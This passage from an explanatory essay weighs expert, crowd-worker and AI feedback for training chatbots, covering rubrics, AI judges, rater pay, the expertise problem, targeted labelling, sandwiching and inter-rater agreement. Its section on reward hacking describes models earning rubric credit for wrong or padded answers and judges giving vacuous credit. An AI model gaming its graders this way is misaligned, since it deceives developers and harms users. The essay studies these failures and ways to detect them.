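Zhang and colleagues found that models write much worse rubrics than people. They had AI judges compare their difficult pairs of answers with no rubric, with a rubric the judge wrote itself, and with a human-written one. For each human-written rubric, two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria from the user's request alone, and a senior reviewer combined their versions.

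One judge, DeepSeek-v3.2, picked the better answer 39% of the time with no rubric, 58% with its own rubric and 85% with the human one. All seven judges in this comparison scored 22 to 28 percentage points higher with human rubrics than with their own. Generating more criteria didn't help. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75% with only two human criteria for each request, compared with 58% with a full rubric of its own.

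The models tended to miss requirements that the user hadn't stated. One user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to ask for the rate. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so it passed an answer that assumed 3% and failed one that asked for the rate. Zhang and colleagues chose pairs because they were hard to judge, so the gap is probably smaller on everyday requests.

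Shah, Hines and colleagues got better results from models on a narrower task in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026). They tested Hyperscribe, which turns recordings of medical consultations into chart entries. Its maker, Canvas Medical, funded the study. For each of 823 cases, two clinicians compared several AI-written notes, chose the best and the worst, and wrote a rubric. The researchers accepted a rubric only if an AI judge, scoring each note three times, always put the clinician's best note above the worst.

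Only 3,060 of the 5,797 rubrics passed. Almost half the time, the clinicians' criteria did not reliably reproduce a single preference between two notes, even though the clinicians could see both notes as they wrote. Some pairs of notes may have been too similar, since one reviewer complained of having to find "a distinction without meaningful difference". Tacit knowledge may also account for some of the failures, since the clinicians reported that some judgements were hard to turn into criteria, especially those about treatment plans, patients' emotions and who had said what.

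The researchers also had a model write a rubric for each case, then compared how the different rubrics ranked ten notes. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match and around 0 when they are unrelated. For the first four versions of Hyperscribe, clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other (0.47 to 0.57) more than with the model's (0.34 to 0.44). For the last three versions, the model's rubrics agreed with the clinicians' (0.42 to 0.46) at least as well as the clinicians' agreed with each other (0.38 to 0.43). This is partly because the clinicians' agreement fell, as most notes by then scored near the maximum and differed too little to rank easily. A clinician's rubric cost about $29.50 in working time, and a model's cost about two cents.

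Much of the difference between these results probably comes from the tasks. Shah and colleagues' model had the transcript and the patient's record, and its rubric only had to check that the note was faithful to them. In Zhang and colleagues' pairs, the deciding requirement was often unwritten. An expert therefore matters most when the standard isn't already in the documents, and a model can do more of the drafting when it is. This fits evidence from schools. *Rubric Spans are Label Representations* (2026) reports that replacing human-written rubrics with a model's sometimes made the scoring of short answers worse, and suggests that the model can miss what the question was meant to teach.

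Experts' rubrics also differ from one another. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three annotators independently wrote rubrics and graded the same answers. Two annotators' scores were within ten percentage points of each other 47% of the time, and an annotator's score was that close to the automated score 40% of the time. The comparison covers only ten assignments, but it suggests some of the difference between a model's rubric and an expert's would also appear between two experts' rubrics.

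Giving a model expert rubrics as examples may improve the style of the rubrics it writes more than their content. In *RubricRAG* (2026), researchers gave a model rubrics that experts had written for similar questions. The model's wording became closer to the experts', but it did less well on a measure of whether its criteria meant the same thing as theirs.

An expert can also edit a rubric drafted by a model. Shah and colleagues let clinicians start from a prefilled rubric and change anything in it. *Rubricon* (2026) presents a method for automatically improving model-written rubrics but still recommends that experts review every one, arguing that this takes far less time than writing them from scratch. An expert who starts from a draft may correct the criteria it lists but overlook a missing one. It may be safer to ask the expert for the two or three most important criteria before showing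 the draft.

### Full marks for a wrong answer

Engineers call it reward hacking when a model's score rises without the improvement that the score is supposed to measure. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of how a rubric allows this. An answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places the city in Asia, and it gets full marks because the rubric checks only the name. In another of the paper's examples, a criterion requires a definition of convergence without specifying what the definition must include, so a wrong one passes.

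The fault may lie with the AI judge or with the rubric, and Mahmoud and colleagues ran experiments to separate the two. They trained models on medical and science questions, using either a weak or a strong AI judge, and had three more capable models grade the same answers. At regular intervals, they took the rubric criteria for which the judge had just begun to give the model credit, and calculated the share for which all three graders denied it. This share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong judge.

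The judges often passed a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part, or gave credit for something the answer only implied. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a similar error, "vacuous credit", in which a judge rewards empty assurances or generic safety advice even though the required content is missing. For example, a judge might accept "watch for any worrying signs" as a warning about breathing.

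A strong judge did not make up for gaps in the rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three capable models to compare a model's medical answers from before and after it was trained with the strong judge. They preferred the trained version's answers on 86% of questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original version's answers on 78% when they judged overall quality without the rubrics. The trained version's answers covered more, but they were wordier, less relevant and less accurate.

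About 90% of the weight in these rubrics went to rewarding an answer for containing something. Less than 9% went to checking that its claims were true or that it left out unwanted content, so the model could usually gain by adding more. Mahmoud and colleagues did not prove that this imbalance caused the decline, and they ran each training set-up only once. The rubrics were model-written, and experts might include more penalties, but nobody can list every way an answer could mislead.

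Even a good rubric becomes less useful during training. Ding and colleagues note that as a model improves, more of its answers meet every criterion, and the score no longer separates a good answer from a slightly better one. The model then becomes more likely to take shortcuts. A person or a model has to keep adding harder criteria.

Yang and colleagues try to find gaps in the rubrics before training starts. One model writes a bad answer meant to satisfy the rubric. If the answer gets full marks and a second model confirms the defect, a third revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad answer then loses marks. After up to seven rounds, the revised rubrics identified the better of two answers 77% of the time on average across nine test sets, compared with 70% for unrevised rubrics. No human takes part, so the process can fix only the defects that a model detects. Any current model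 can detect an obvious error such as placing Paris in Asia, but it may take a physician to notice a slightly wrong dose for an unusual patient.

### What to leave to the expert and what to the engineer

The expert is needed most to set the criteria, their weights and the exceptions. A physician can judge, for example, how serious a dangerous omission is compared with a harmful recommendation. Exceptions are especially easy to miss. Many children with a fever can stay at home, but a two-week-old baby needs urgent medical attention, so a reply that suits most parents could be disastrous for this baby. Gunjal and colleagues make a similar point about pitfalls, saying that predicting a model's most serious errors often takes human intuition and knowledge of the field.

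The engineer can turn the expert's criteria into questions that an AI judge can answer consistently. In *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses* (2026), a study of physics exams, an AI agreed with instructors more on criteria tied to explicit evidence than on those that required interpretation. Human markers also found it harder to be consistent when they had to weigh several parts of the reasoning together. An engineer might therefore replace "takes the parent's worry seriously" with the more specific "answers the question the parent asked before giving other advice".

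But the specific version may not be what the physician meant. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying a rubric's wording without human input made AI judges agree more with each other but not with people. Rewording can also accidentally change how much a criterion counts. If an engineer splits a three-point criterion about the child's age and weight into two three-point criteria, that part of the answer counts double. For both reasons, the expert should see the final version.

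The engineer also has to set up the AI judge. Rao and Callison-Burch's software checks each criterion separately, so that a good impression on one doesn't affect the rest, and it lets the judge mark a criterion as one it can't assess. It can also give the judge examples that people have graded. On chemistry exam answers, five examples raised the judge's agreement with human graders from 78% to 81%, though the judge got 32 decisions wrong that it had previously got right.

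To detect gaming, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) recommends having both the training judge and a stronger judge from a different model family mark the same set of answers every 20 training steps. The engineer can then track how many criteria the training judge passes but the stronger judge rejects. This comparison finds the training judge's mistakes but not flaws in the rubric, because both judges apply the same criteria. To find a missing criterion, the engineer could show a physician some of the highest-scoring answers without the rubric and ask whether they are safe to send to a parent.

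## When is expert feedback worth its cost over feedback from crowd workers or an AI?

Expert feedback is worth its price mainly when cheaper raters would make the same mistake. If crowd workers make only random mistakes, a developer can hire several for each answer and use the majority choice. But if most of them prefer a reply that recommends aspirin for a child because it sounds confident and kind, hiring more of them makes the developer more certain of the wrong choice.

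### What an hour of expertise costs

CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs* reports that AI training jobs at the company Mercor pay $105 an hour on average, according to Mercor. Experts in psychiatry earn up to $350, and "generalists", who look for errors in AI search results, earn $50. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish report, cites figures that Mercor compiled from job sites, in which simple tasks pay $12 to $25 an hour and the average AI trainer earns $31. An hour of an expert's time therefore costs roughly four to nine times as much as an hour of simple work.

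Rates vary widely even within a profession. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares the rates that platforms advertise. In early December 2026, platforms' median rates for medicine and nursing ranged from $37 an hour at Invisible to $180 at Handshake AI, and their median rates for law ranged from $20 to $141. The rates differ partly because platforms hire in different countries. But even among jobs open to US residents, the median for law, medicine and finance was $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners.

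The best-known rates are far from typical. PYMNTS, citing a Bloomberg report from October 2026, mentions $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney, and Al Bayan's *الراتب 1000 دولار في الساعة.. لماذا يخشى أصحاب هذه الوظائف من المستقبل؟* (2026) mentions $1,000 for partners in venture capital firms. Dagens PS describes a company that promised at least €26 an hour for labelling data in Swedish, but workers on LinkedIn reported earning as little as €3.

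Pay is also a poor measure of what a rater knows. Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026) summarises an essay by Julián Posada, a Yale researcher who has interviewed platform workers for six years. Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, advertises up to $180 an hour for US doctors who evaluate AI answers, and up to $7.50 for work in Tagalog in the Philippines. A Tagalog speaker, though paid less, is the expert at spotting confusing or insulting phrases that an American doctor would miss.

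Expert feedback costs the developer more than the expert earns, because the platform takes a share. Mercor's annualised revenue passed $2 billion in June 2026, according to Dagens PS, and the company pays contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $1.5 billion a year. If both figures describe the same period, developers pay roughly a third more than the experts receive.

### Are experts scarce?

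Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, told Fast Company that AI laboratories want three to four times as much expert work as his company can supply. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (November 2026), Foody claimed that Mercor has more than five million experts in its network and that demand for specialised knowledge grows as models improve. He was announcing a $750 million investment, so he had an incentive to sound optimistic.

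The number of experts who actually work is much smaller. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That is about $133 each a day, or little more than an hour's work at the company's average rate. Many presumably fit the work around another job. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* reports that Mercor claims to accept only 1% to 2% of applicants, so applicants don't seem to be scarce. Suitable people probably offer too few hours, and the shortage may be worst in small specialties.

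Spending figures are better evidence of demand than a chief executive's estimate. In February 2026, Foody told Gold that Mercor was paying out more than $1 million a day. By August, its payments had roughly quadrupled. Hornstein and Weinberg report in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* that the annualised AI training revenue of Handshake, a competitor, has risen from $550 million to nearly $1 billion.

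A developer that pays for an expert may still not get the expert's full attention. A Mercor spokeswoman said in Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* that the company had caught some contractors using AI to critique the AI, which is one reason it makes them install time-tracking software. When this happens, the developer pays expert rates for AI feedback. Clients can also waste expertise by allowing too little time for each task. A communications specialist told Bianet that one client sharply cut the time per task and that she wasn't paid for tasks that ran over. A specialist in that position has to skip the careful checking that justified the higher rate.

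Costs could rise further if courts decide that these contractors are employees. Infobae describes a Texas lawsuit alleging that Mercor misclassified lawyers, doctors and engineers as contractors and deducted hours before paying them. In California, Scale AI and other defendants agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle workers' claims about unpaid wages and expenses, but denied breaking the law.

### The expertise problem

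Even a well-paid expert is reliable on only some questions. A paediatrician may be excellent at judging advice about fevers but no better than a layperson at judging advice about tax. *The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) points out that standard methods of training on human feedback ignore this and treat every comparison as if it came from the same person, so a guess counts as much as a professional judgement.

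Daniels-Koch and Freedman describe a rater's reliability with a number, β (beta). If reply A has true value r_A and reply B has true value r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-β(r_A - r_B)))

When β is 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula that engineers use to train reward models. If reply A is better by 1, a rater with a β of 3 chooses it 95% of the time, one with a β of 1 chooses it 73% of the time, and one with a β of 0.2 chooses it 55% of the time, which is close to chance. β depends on the pair of replies as well as the rater, so a paediatrician might have a β of 3 on fevers and 0.2 on tax. Since nobody can observe β directly, the expertise problem is to learn who is reliable on which topics and to choose raters and questions accordingly.

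To measure how much the choice of rater matters, Daniels-Koch and Freedman trained programs on two simple simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a two-legged figure walk. Four simulated raters compared short clips of the program's behaviour. Each rater was most reliable in one region of the task and less reliable further from it. One version of the experiment sent each comparison to a random rater, and the other sent it to the rater with the highest β, meaning the most reliable rater for that comparison.

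Choosing the best rater raised the average final score from 396 to 756 on the pole task and from 259 to 890 on the walking task. Each average comes from only five runs, and the pole scores varied a lot between runs. The walking result is stronger evidence because the scores with the best rater were consistently high.

Some comparisons require more expertise than any one rater has. If one reply gives better advice about a rash and the other gives a safer drug dose, neither a dermatologist nor a pharmacist can easily say which is better overall. Daniels-Koch and Freedman tried to avoid such cases by having raters compare similar clips. This lowered the score on the pole task to 580, possibly because the program often learned little from similar clips. Selecting clips for both similarity and the reward model's uncertainty about them produced higher scores, 794 and 939. An engineer working with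 real experts could instead split the question and ask the pharmacist only about the dose.

The researchers set each rater's reliability (β) themselves, so the experiment gives the training program information that it would not have in practice. They acknowledge that a real person's reliability would have to be estimated, and suggest inferring it from how consistently the person answers similar questions or training a second model to predict it. Their early attempts suggested that this would be difficult. A rater can also be consistent without being reliable, for example by always preferring the longer answer.

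Later work has made progress where decisions have observable results. *Expertise Trees Resolve Knowledge Limitations in Collective Decision-Making* (2023) presents a method that divides cases into groups and uses feedback on earlier decisions to learn, separately for each group, how to use the experts' advice. This could suit a hospital that finds out whether a treatment worked. A chatbot developer rarely finds out what happened to the child with the fever, so the method would have much less feedback to learn from.

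Developers mostly use simple rules to match raters to items. Wang and colleagues required relevant degrees for science and mathematics, and Ouyang and colleagues told raters to skip items beyond their knowledge. The first rule can be too broad, because skill is often narrower than a qualification. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) reports that experienced surgeons have little advantage even on training exercises designed to resemble their own work. It also describes chess experiments in which strong players solved four puzzles with the same trick, then reused it on the fifth and missed a better solution that weaker players found. A physician who has just rated forty replies about ordinary viruses might similarly miss the one that calls for a different approach. The second rule depends on raters recognizing when an item is beyond their knowledge.

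### How many crowd workers equal one expert?

The formula also allows a rough comparison of costs. Suppose an expert with a β of 3 charges $105 an hour and crowd workers charge $12. If each crowd worker picks the better reply 73% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority of eleven workers will be right about 95% of the time, the same as the expert. If everyone works at the same speed, the two options cost nearly the same, at $132 for an hour from all eleven workers and $105 for an hour from the expert. The expert would be the better value on a slightly harder question, and the crowd on a slightly easier one.

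If crowd workers are right only 55% of the time, the developer needs about 270 of them to match the expert, at a cost of more than $3,000. If they are right only 45% of the time, because the worse reply is more appealing, adding people makes the majority vote less reliable, so the developer can't make up for their errors by hiring more of them at lower wages.

Crowd workers read the same persuasive sentences and share many misconceptions, so their mistakes are rarely independent. This makes a large crowd less useful than the calculation suggests. Experts share misconceptions too, but on medical questions they probably share fewer of the ones that would harm a patient.

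### Experts, lay users and an AI judge on the same answers

The best direct comparison would show the same answers to experts, lay people and an AI. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) came close to this in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*. They recruited ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists and wrote 25 prompts for each field. For every prompt, the experts saw one answer from GPT-4o and one from the older GPT-3.5, in random order, and chose the better one. GPT-4 then judged the same pairs, and so did ten lay users per field, recruited through the research platform Prolific.

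| | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |
| Experts with the AI judge | 64% | 60% |
| Experts with the AI judge playing an expert | 68% | 64% |
| Lay users with the AI judge | 80% | 80% |
| Lay users with the AI judge playing an expert | 76% | 76% |

With only two answers to choose from, random guessing would have produced about 50% agreement. The AI judge did only modestly better than that at predicting which answer a dietitian or psychologist would prefer, but it predicted lay users' choices quite well. Szymanski and colleagues suspect this is because developers mostly train models on feedback from lay people.

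The dietitians also disagreed with each other, so even a perfect judge could not have agreed with all of them. If each pair had one right answer and the dietitians made independent mistakes, their 75% agreement would mean that each dietitian chose the right answer, and so would agree with a perfect judge, about 85% of the time. The AI judge's 64% would then fall further short than a comparison with the 75% suggests.

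Small numbers make the details less certain. The AI judge's percentages all match whole numbers of prompts out of 25. If Szymanski and colleagues calculated them that way, telling the AI to act as an expert changed the result on only one prompt in each field, and the gap between lay users and dietitians was four prompts. They report a statistically significant difference between lay users and experts, presumably because they counted each person's rating separately, but ten people's ratings of the same answer are not ten independent pieces of evidence. They also don't report how often lay users agreed with the experts.

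The reasons experts gave are more convincing than the percentages. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it gave the user a probable diagnosis based on a couple of vague symptoms. A dietitian objected to an answer for someone with diabetes because it didn't warn clearly enough about the dangers of a ketogenic diet. The AI judge often missed problems like these, and its explanations tended to repeat the prompt or the answer. It also treated more detailed answers as clearer, whereas the psychologists worried that a long list of symptoms could overwhelm an anxious reader.

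An untrained reader could easily make the same mistakes as the judge, because a confident diagnosis looks helpful and extra detail looks thorough. If crowd workers share those mistakes, a developer can't correct an AI judge's errors by checking it against their ratings. The judge's 80% agreement with crowd workers would make it look trustworthy, even though the psychologists would still disagree with it on about two answers in five.

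This study used models that are now several generations old, and stronger judges do better. The best commercial model that Buckley and colleagues tested did about as well as physicians on most of the clinical tasks in their study, but not on patient management. A developer now can't assume either that experts will beat an AI judge on a given specialist task or that the judge will match them.

A developer can test fairly cheaply whether expert feedback is worth paying for. Szymanski and colleagues paid each expert $75 for 25 comparisons with written reasons, or $3 per comparison, so ten experts cost $750. Before deciding whether to buy thousands of expert ratings, a developer could run the same test on its own chatbot and a current AI judge. It should probably use more than 25 prompts, since a few unusual ones can change the result.

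The same comparison may also show that experts should do something other than rate answers. Human-written criteria improved the AI judges that Zhang and colleagues tested, and a small amount of scoring by physicians improved the judge that Buckley and colleagues trained. A developer with $10,000 to spend on physicians may therefore gain more from good criteria and a few dozen carefully scored cases than from about 3,000 quick comparisons.

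### Can 6% of the labels do the work of all of them?

Developers can also save money by asking people only about the hardest comparisons. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) report that their method, reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback (RLTHF), matches full human labelling with 6% to 7% of the human work. If the result applied to experts paid $3 per label, labelling 6% of the 161,000 comparisons in one of their datasets would cost about $29,000, compared with $483,000 for all of them.

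First, an AI (GPT-4o in the main experiments) labels the better answer in every pair. Engineers train a reward model on these labels, then compare its scores for the two answers in each pair. In most pairs, the labelled winner scores much higher, which suggests that the AI's label follows a consistent pattern. In the others, the scores are close or the labelled loser scores higher, so the AI probably found these pairs difficult or got them wrong.

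The program reverses the labels that conflict most strongly with the pattern, without human review. People label the next most doubtful pairs. The engineers then train a new reward model on the AI labels that seem most reliable and on the human labels, which they repeat four times in the data to give them more influence. They run this cycle several times, then use the final reward model to label the whole dataset.

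Xu and colleagues tested the method on two public datasets, one of conversations with an assistant and one of summaries of Reddit posts. On the conversations, GPT-4o's labels matched the reference labels 74.7% of the time, while the reward model reached 89.6% with human labels for 6% of the data. On the summaries, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels for 7% of the data. Having people label the same number of randomly chosen pairs helped much less. Running the cycles without human labels barely changed accuracy, so the gains clearly depended on those labels.

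But Xu and colleagues reused labels that came with the datasets, so no dietitian, doctor or other specialist labelled anything for the experiment. They mention experts only when arguing for the method, where they point out that a company's own specialists may be the only people allowed to see all of its data.

The reference labels weren't purely human either. Xu and colleagues thought many of the original labels were wrong, so they trained a reward model on all of them and reversed the ones that didn't match its predictions. This changed 25% of the labels for conversations and 20% of those for summaries. They then treated the corrected set as the truth, and whenever their method called for a human label, it received one from this set.

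This makes the task easier, because one reward model had already removed the labels that didn't fit a pattern it could learn before another had to learn from the rest. Some of the removed labels were surely careless errors, but developers hire experts for judgements that go against the general pattern. If a physician rejects an otherwise excellent reply because the baby is only two weeks old, this kind of cleaning might reverse the physician's label.

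Xu and colleagues also trained chatbots on the different sets of labels. Another AI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared their answers with those of a chatbot without this training. The percentages are how often Claude preferred the newly trained chatbot's answers.

| Labels used in training | Conversations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's labels only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| All original human labels | 51.0% | 59.4% |
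| All human labels after correction | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| RLTHF, with 6% to 7% human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |

The targeted method did better than full labelling on both datasets, which Xu and colleagues attribute to leaving out noisy data. More surprisingly, the original human labels added less than two percentage points over GPT-4o's labels on either dataset. An AI judge may favour models trained on AI labels because its preferences resemble those in the labels. Still, the result suggests that for everyday conversations and summaries, paying people to label everything was already poor value by early 2025.

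The method may work less well on specialist questions, because it assumes that the AI is usually right when its labels follow a clear pattern. People check fewer than 0.1% of the pairs from the most confident group. If the AI consistently prefers answers that offer a diagnosis, the reward model will easily learn to score such answers highly, and a psychologist may never see the pairs that most need correcting. A developer using the method in medicine should also send experts a random sample of the cases that look easy.

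### Sandwiching

Developers might need fewer experts if non-experts could judge specialist answers with an AI's help. Researchers can test this through sandwiching, which uses a task on which a model does better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts try to reach expert-level answers with the model's help but without consulting an expert, and experts grade the results at the end. If the non-experts come close to expert level, the same method might also help where no expert is available or where a model knows more than any expert.

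Bowman, Hyun and colleagues reported early experiments of this kind in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Participants answered exam questions from many fields, and questions about long passages they had too little time to read properly. They could chat with an AI assistant they knew to be unreliable. With its help, they did substantially better than the assistant alone, and better than they did on their own.

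Later researchers tried giving people opposing arguments instead of advice from one assistant. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had two models argue for different answers to a question about a story that only the models could read. Human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had no help. Unlike a single assistant, each model in a debate has an opponent that can win by exposing its mistakes.

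Both results are encouraging, but neither shows that a lay person can replace a physician. Khan and colleagues' models were "experts" only because they had the text, which they could quote to support a claim. Clinical judgement often can't be supported this way, so if two models argue about whether a baby looks seriously ill, a parent may be unable to tell which argument is sound. The early exam questions are also now too easy for this purpose, because current models answer most of them correctly without human help.

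In the dietetics and mental health results, lay users already agreed with the AI judge 80% of the time. If they had asked the same AI for advice, they would probably have agreed with it even more, without necessarily moving closer to the psychologists. A sandwiching test therefore has to compare the non-experts' final judgements with those of experts, because greater confidence or agreement among the non-experts could mean only that the AI has persuaded them.

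### When to pay for an expert

An expert is most valuable when an answer contains errors that a lay reader can't see, such as a premature diagnosis that reads like good advice. Anyone can recognize a rude or rambling reply, so it would be wasteful to pay a psychiatrist $350 an hour to find the rude ones. A single reply may need a lay reader to judge whether it is easy to follow and a physician to judge whether it is safe.

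Experts add less when a computer can check the answer. iFeng's feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) explains that models became good at programming partly because software can test whether code runs. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies have spent billions of dollars on professionals who write standards for good work. Code that passes a test may still be insecure or hard to maintain, so it is still worth paying programmers to judge those qualities.

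But the lack of a checkable answer isn't enough to justify paying for experts. Mercor hired comedians from the Harvard Lampoon, a student humour magazine, to write jokes and rubrics for a model. Foody told Gold that this was difficult because people find different things funny, and that Mercor would need experts who understood humour in different places. A comedian's rating is useful if the developer wants that comedian's style. It is much less useful for predicting what a user in another country will laugh at, and a broad sample of users may be cheaper and more informative. Expert ratings are more useful in fields such as medicine, where professionals share evidence and standards, even if they sometimes disagree about how to apply them.

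The harm an error would cause matters as much as the difficulty of spotting it. If a mistake would cause $100,000 worth of harm, a $3 expert check pays for itself if it lowers the chance of that mistake by just 3 in 100,000. The same check is hardly ever worth it to catch a weak birthday poem. In training, one judgement can also influence replies to many users, which raises the value of getting a dangerous case right. A developer should be willing to spend heavily on expert feedback for medical emergencies, even though they make up a tiny share of conversations.

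These conditions change as models improve. A speech and language consultant who worked with Mercor found that a model learned so quickly from her corrections that her help was needed much less within weeks, according to Al Bayan. Dagens PS reports that the mathematician Bogdan Grechuk, who trains models for Surge AI, writes problems that he believes no model will solve for two years, then gets the answer from the latest ChatGPT in half an hour. Foody may still be right that total demand will grow, because developers can move on to harder tasks and new professions. But a developer that found experts worth their cost on last year's model should test whether they still find errors that its current AI judge misses.

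## What can be done when experts disagree?

Two paediatricians may disagree about a reply for several reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. Suppose a reply tells a parent to keep a feverish baby at home, and one paediatrician calls it safe while the other calls it unsafe. One may have made a mistake, such as overlooking that the baby is two weeks old. The instructions may have been unclear, so that one took "safe" to mean free of harmful advice and the other took it to mean containing every necessary warning. If the parent never gave the baby's age, the paediatricians may have assumed different ages. They may also follow rival schools of practice, one that tests feverish babies early and one that watches and waits. Or they may agree about the risks but differ in values, weighing a missed infection against a needless night in hospital differently.

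*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) gives a similar list, based on 132 publications and interviews with ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects. It recommends retraining raters who make errors, rewriting unclear instructions, and repairing or dropping items that lack necessary information. It groups differences between schools of thought and differences in values together as subjectivity, and again suggests better instructions. Even clear instructions about which standard to apply can't show that the standard is right. The paper also cites research in which managers treated all disagreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of raters, although disagreement on that scale usually indicates a fault in the task.

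An easy way to detect slips is to show the same expert the same reply again some weeks later. Researchers hardly ever do this. Harvey and colleagues cite a search of more than 80,000 language technology papers that found only 56 reporting such a check. If both paediatricians repeat their verdicts, the developer can ask for their reasons and supply any missing facts. In *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?* (2026), language teachers who had rated AI comments on students' essays sometimes reviewed a disagreement and each defended their own rating. Those cases look like real differences over how to teach.

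Many disagreements turn out to be trivial. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), experts answered 500 questions about the records of patients with a blood cancer, and their answers matched on 326. Among the disagreements that went to adjudication, 39% were between interchangeable answers, 36% made no clinical difference, and 8% were clinically significant.

### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

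Two doctors who call most answers safe will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)

Here p_o is the share of answers on which the two doctors agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each doctor uses each label. Suppose they judge 100 answers. They agree that 70 are safe and 10 are unsafe, and disagree on the other 20, with each doctor calling 10 of those unsafe. Then p_o is 0.80. Each doctor calls 80 answers safe and 20 unsafe, so p_e is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Kappa is (0.80 - 0.68)/(1 - 0.68) = 0.375. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

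The low kappa reflects a real problem, because when one of these doctors calls an answer unsafe, the other agrees only half the time. If they had agreed on 40 safe and 40 unsafe answers, their raw agreement would still be 80%, but kappa would be 0.6. OpenAI's clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. If each had called half the replies desirable, their kappa would be 0.42 to 0.54.

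Kappa can be low even when raters usually agree, if nearly every item gets the same label. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three people agreed 97% of the time on whether a model had carried out a step of legal reasoning, yet a version of kappa for several raters was only 0.14. The paper treats this as a side effect of the lopsided labels, which is reasonable when measuring how good the model usually is, but less so when looking for rare failures. Two doctors who each flag two answers in 100 as dangerous, but never the same two, agree 96% of the time and have a kappa slightly below zero. A developer should therefore report raw agreement, kappa, and how often the raters agree on the dangerous answers.

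### Recent measurements in mental health, medicine and law

Some of the lowest agreement comes from psychiatry. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists practised together for 90 minutes, then rated 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health. They scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the replies, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. Researchers usually call reliability below 0.40 poor. The psychiatrists differed most over replies involving hallucinations or suicidal thoughts and least over replies about ADHD.

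The three psychiatrists agreed least about boundaries, meaning how clearly a reply states the AI's limits. One gave 92% of the replies a 2 and explained afterwards that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists were applying different clinical philosophies, not making mistakes. The interviews support this, but there were only three raters and each scored each reply once, so the study can't show how often each would have given the same score again.

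A strict rater and a lenient one can give replies different scores but rank them in the same order, and a reward model trained on comparisons needs only the order. This doesn't help much with ratings on boundaries, since a psychiatrist who gives almost every reply a 2 provides almost no order to learn from.

Other work on mental health suggests that agreement depends on which quality experts rate. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support, two experts had a kappa of 0.80 on how much a reply soothed the user, 0.69 on reframing and 0.40 on endorsing. Some disagreements are extreme. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) reports 229 disagreements between clinicians, and in 27.5% of them one clinician chose "Best Practice" and the other "High Potential for Harm".

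Physicians agree more often when they score answers against a detailed rubric. In the study by Buckley and colleagues, their scores matched 77% of the time on one set of diagnostic cases and 88% on a set of emergency cases. In Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues' *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), two oncologists agreed less often about proposed treatments for invented lung cancer patients. They gave the same label to 34 of 50 proposals (kappa 0.55), though the researchers had deliberately included many hard cases. The oncologists mostly disagreed about whether a case contained enough information and whether an acceptable treatment was the preferred one.

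Agreement among lawyers varies as widely. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two experts scored an AI's summaries of the issues in court judgments. Their scores for every quality were within one point of each other at least 89% of the time, and most were near the top of the five-point scale. In *AIReg-Bench* (2025), legal experts assessed technical documents for compliance with the EU's AI Act, and their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.65. Alpha resembles kappa but can handle more than two raters and scores on a scale.

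Experts can disagree because their grading instructions are incomplete. In Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues' *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners graded the same 15 Thai bar examination answers, which came from four people and one AI. Agreement (alpha) was 0.75 on two of the three questions. On the other it was -0.34, because the official rules don't specify how to grade an answer that reaches the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law. One examiner gave such an answer 1 out of 10, and the others gave it 7 and 8. The study revealed this gap in the rules, but 15 answers are too few to estimate how often examiners disagree in general.

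### One expert, a majority vote or a panel

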